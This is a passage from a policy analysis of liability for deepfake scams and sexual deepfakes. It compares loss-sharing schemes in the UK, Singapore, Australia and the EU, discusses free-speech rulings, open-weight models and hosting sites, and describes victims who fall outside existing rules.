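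Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, covers phone companies as well as banks. A bank that failed in its duties, such as sending real-time payment alerts, bears the whole loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. This gives each company a reason to follow the rules, but the scheme covers only phishing, where criminals steal a customer's login details and make the payment themselves. It doesn't help a customer who approved the payment after watching a deepfake.

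Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, covers digital platforms as well as banks and phone companies. Businesses in the sectors that the government designates must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with penalties of around A$50 million or more. Victims can seek compensation from a company that failed to meet its obligations, and a single complaints body can divide the loss among several companies. The framework leaves much of the detail to industry codes, and it is too new to show whether the threat of sharing losses reduces scam losses.

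EU negotiators agreed on another arrangement in November 2025 as part of new payment rules. A bank that has refunded a victim will be able to recover the money from a platform that knew about the fraudulent content and didn't remove it. This is easier for the victim, who deals with one company instead of suing two. But the platform has to pay only after somebody has reported the content, and the automatic right to a refund mainly covers fraud in which criminals impersonate the customer's own bank.

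| Scheme | Who can have to pay | Would it cover the woman in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Sending and receiving payment firms | Yes, up to £85,000, if she paid within the UK |
| Singapore | Bank, then phone company | No, because she approved the payments |
| Australia | Banks, phone companies and platforms | If one of them failed in its duties |
| EU agreement | Bank, then a platform that ignored a warning | Only in limited circumstances |

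A victim is most likely to get a refund under Britain's scheme, but Australia's gives platforms the strongest reason to check advertisers. A country could combine the two by having banks refund victims promptly and then recover part of the money from any platform or phone company that failed to take specified precautions.

### Liability along the whole supply chain

More ambitious proposals would also hold developers responsible. The 2024 open letter *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, whose signatories included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, called for criminal penalties for people who knowingly create or help spread harmful deepfakes. It also asked governments to make developers and distributors liable if their safeguards are too easy to get round.

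Supporters of dividing liability argue that deepfakes depend on several companies, each of which can blame the next. A developer can say users misuse its tool, while a platform can say it didn't make the content. If each is liable for its own part, both have a reason to improve.

It is difficult to decide who should pay the fraudster's share when the fraudster cannot be found. Suppose the victim lost €100,000 and a court holds the fraudster 60% responsible, the platform 30% and the victim's bank 10%. If each company pays only its own share, the victim recovers €40,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full amount from either company. If the companies then split the fraudster's share in proportion to their own responsibility, the platform pays €75,000 and the bank €25,000. This protects the victim, but the bank pays 25% of the loss despite being only 10% responsible.

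Joint liability is easier to defend for companies that dealt directly with the fraudster and skipped an easy check. It is harder to justify for the developer, whose system may have generated a harmless-looking video of a man talking about shares. A sensible compromise would make developers liable when they fail to take a defined precaution, such as checking consent before cloning a voice, and protect those that take it. Without a defined precaution, "too easily circumvented" is a vague standard. The EU's comparison with state-of-the-art safeguards is better, though applying it will require public test results that show what the state of the art is.

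The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends general product liability rules to software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the woman couldn't use it to recover her savings.

### Objections about free speech

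Laws against deceptive content can also punish political jokes. In 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign video with an imitation of her voice, and then challenged two California laws on election deepfakes. Judge John Mendez struck down both in August 2025. He found that the first, which restricted the distribution of deceptive election content, violated the constitutional right to free speech. He struck down the second, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because of Section 230, a federal law that generally prevents courts from treating platforms as the publishers of what their users post.

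The judge's earlier order shows how a required label can become a form of censorship. California exempted parody only if it carried a label at least as large as the largest other text in the video, and on Kohls's video that label would have filled the screen.

The rulings don't make every deepfake law unconstitutional. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a false statement doesn't lose protection just because it is false, but several justices distinguished lies that cause specific harm, such as fraud. A scam advert is fraud, so a law against it is much easier to defend than a law against misleading political videos. The supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have also upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, relying partly on privacy. A defendant might argue that a synthetic picture reveals nothing private, but the person depicted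 still has a strong interest in not appearing in pornography.

Section 230 may also give platforms less protection for adverts than for ordinary posts. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest to continue a case against Meta over scam adverts that used his image. The judge wasn't persuaded at that stage that the law protected Meta, because Meta's advertising tools might have helped determine what the adverts looked like. The ruling didn't establish that Meta was liable.

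Even if the targeted content is illegal, liability for missed fakes encourages platforms to remove too much, as does the Take It Down Act's short deadline. Lawmakers can reduce this by holding platforms liable only when they fail to take specified precautions, and by penalising false reports. They can also treat adverts more strictly than ordinary posts, because delaying an investment advert by a day matters much less than delaying a video of police violence.

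The notes to the EU's Digital Omnibus defend the nudification ban as a proportionate limit on expression because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people, made more explicit without their consent. A satirist can still draw a politician naked in a cartoon. An equally precise ban on election deepfakes would be harder to write, because officials would have to decide which political claims are false.

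### Small developers and open-weight models

Liability costs small developers proportionately more. A large company can pay lawyers and testers for every product, but a three-person start-up may decide not to release an image tool. In response, California exempts generators with a million monthly users or fewer, and the EU limits fines for small firms.

Both responses also benefit bad actors, because a nudification site may be a small firm too. If it has a turnover of €2 million, the EU's maximum fine is 7% of turnover, or €140,000, instead of €35 million. An order to take the service off the market would be a stronger threat. A better approach would reduce paperwork for small developers but apply the same ban to any company whose product exists to make illegal images.

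Responsibility is harder to assign for open-weight models because their developers can't supervise what users do after downloading them. Critics fear that liability for every later misuse would end open releases, which academics and small companies rely on. Part of the answer is to charge the person who turns a model into a harmful product. Mantzarlis found that at least two nudification sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, from Alibaba. The site operators should bear the main responsibility because they choose the purpose, write the menu of sexual poses and take the money.

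EU law broadly takes this approach. Open-source AI systems have to comply with the nudification ban and the marking rules, but under the Commission's guidelines, the marking duty doesn't apply to developers who release only a component, such as a model. A company that modifies an existing system and offers it under its own name becomes the provider of the new system. Under the nudification ban, what counts as a reasonable correction after misuse depends partly on how the developer released the system, so open-source developers don't have to make corrections that are impossible for them.

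Responsibility can also fall on the sites that host models. An AI Forensics audit of Spaces, the online demonstrations on Hugging Face, found that only 3% of those examined moderated their output, according to The Next Web. Hugging Face's rules prohibit non-consensual sexual images. A ban on consumer apps that make such images may not cover a demonstration that nobody advertises for that use. The argument that nobody can control a downloaded model doesn't apply when the model runs on a host's own servers, because the host can block its output.

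From January 2027, California will prohibit sites that offer models for download from knowingly providing systems that fail to add the required origin data. Users could still remove the marking code after downloading a model, but casual users would more often start with a version that marks its output.

### Where nobody answers

Deborah Del Mastro, the mother in the fake kidnapping call, still has nobody to claim against. US federal law generally makes banks refund electronic payments that a customer didn't authorise, but she sent the money herself. She would have to identify the cloning company before she could argue that it should have checked for consent. Singapore's scheme wouldn't help someone in her position either, and Britain's wouldn't cover a transfer abroad.

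A teenager who makes a sexual image of a classmate with a downloaded model can also fall outside the rules. The EU ban applies only to providers and professional users, so it does not cover him. An EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise some sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only when someone makes them accessible to the public, which may not include showing the image to three friends on a phone. The American law applies only to images published online. Britain has made creating such an image an offence in itself, which closes the gap for adults who deserve prosecution. Prosecution is a less satisfactory answer for a 14-year-old, and his victim is unlikely to recover much money from him.

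If an individual posts a fake video of an election candidate in a personal capacity, the EU's disclosure duty doesn't apply to that person, and the platform has only its general duty to manage risks. The candidate may be able to sue for defamation if she can identify the poster, but a judgment two years later won't change the election result.

People harmed by safeguards have even less protection. A photographer can appeal under the Digital Services Act if a platform wrongly restricts her picture of a protest as fake. But if she wins, the platform normally owes her no compensation for the days when the picture was hidden or disbelieved.
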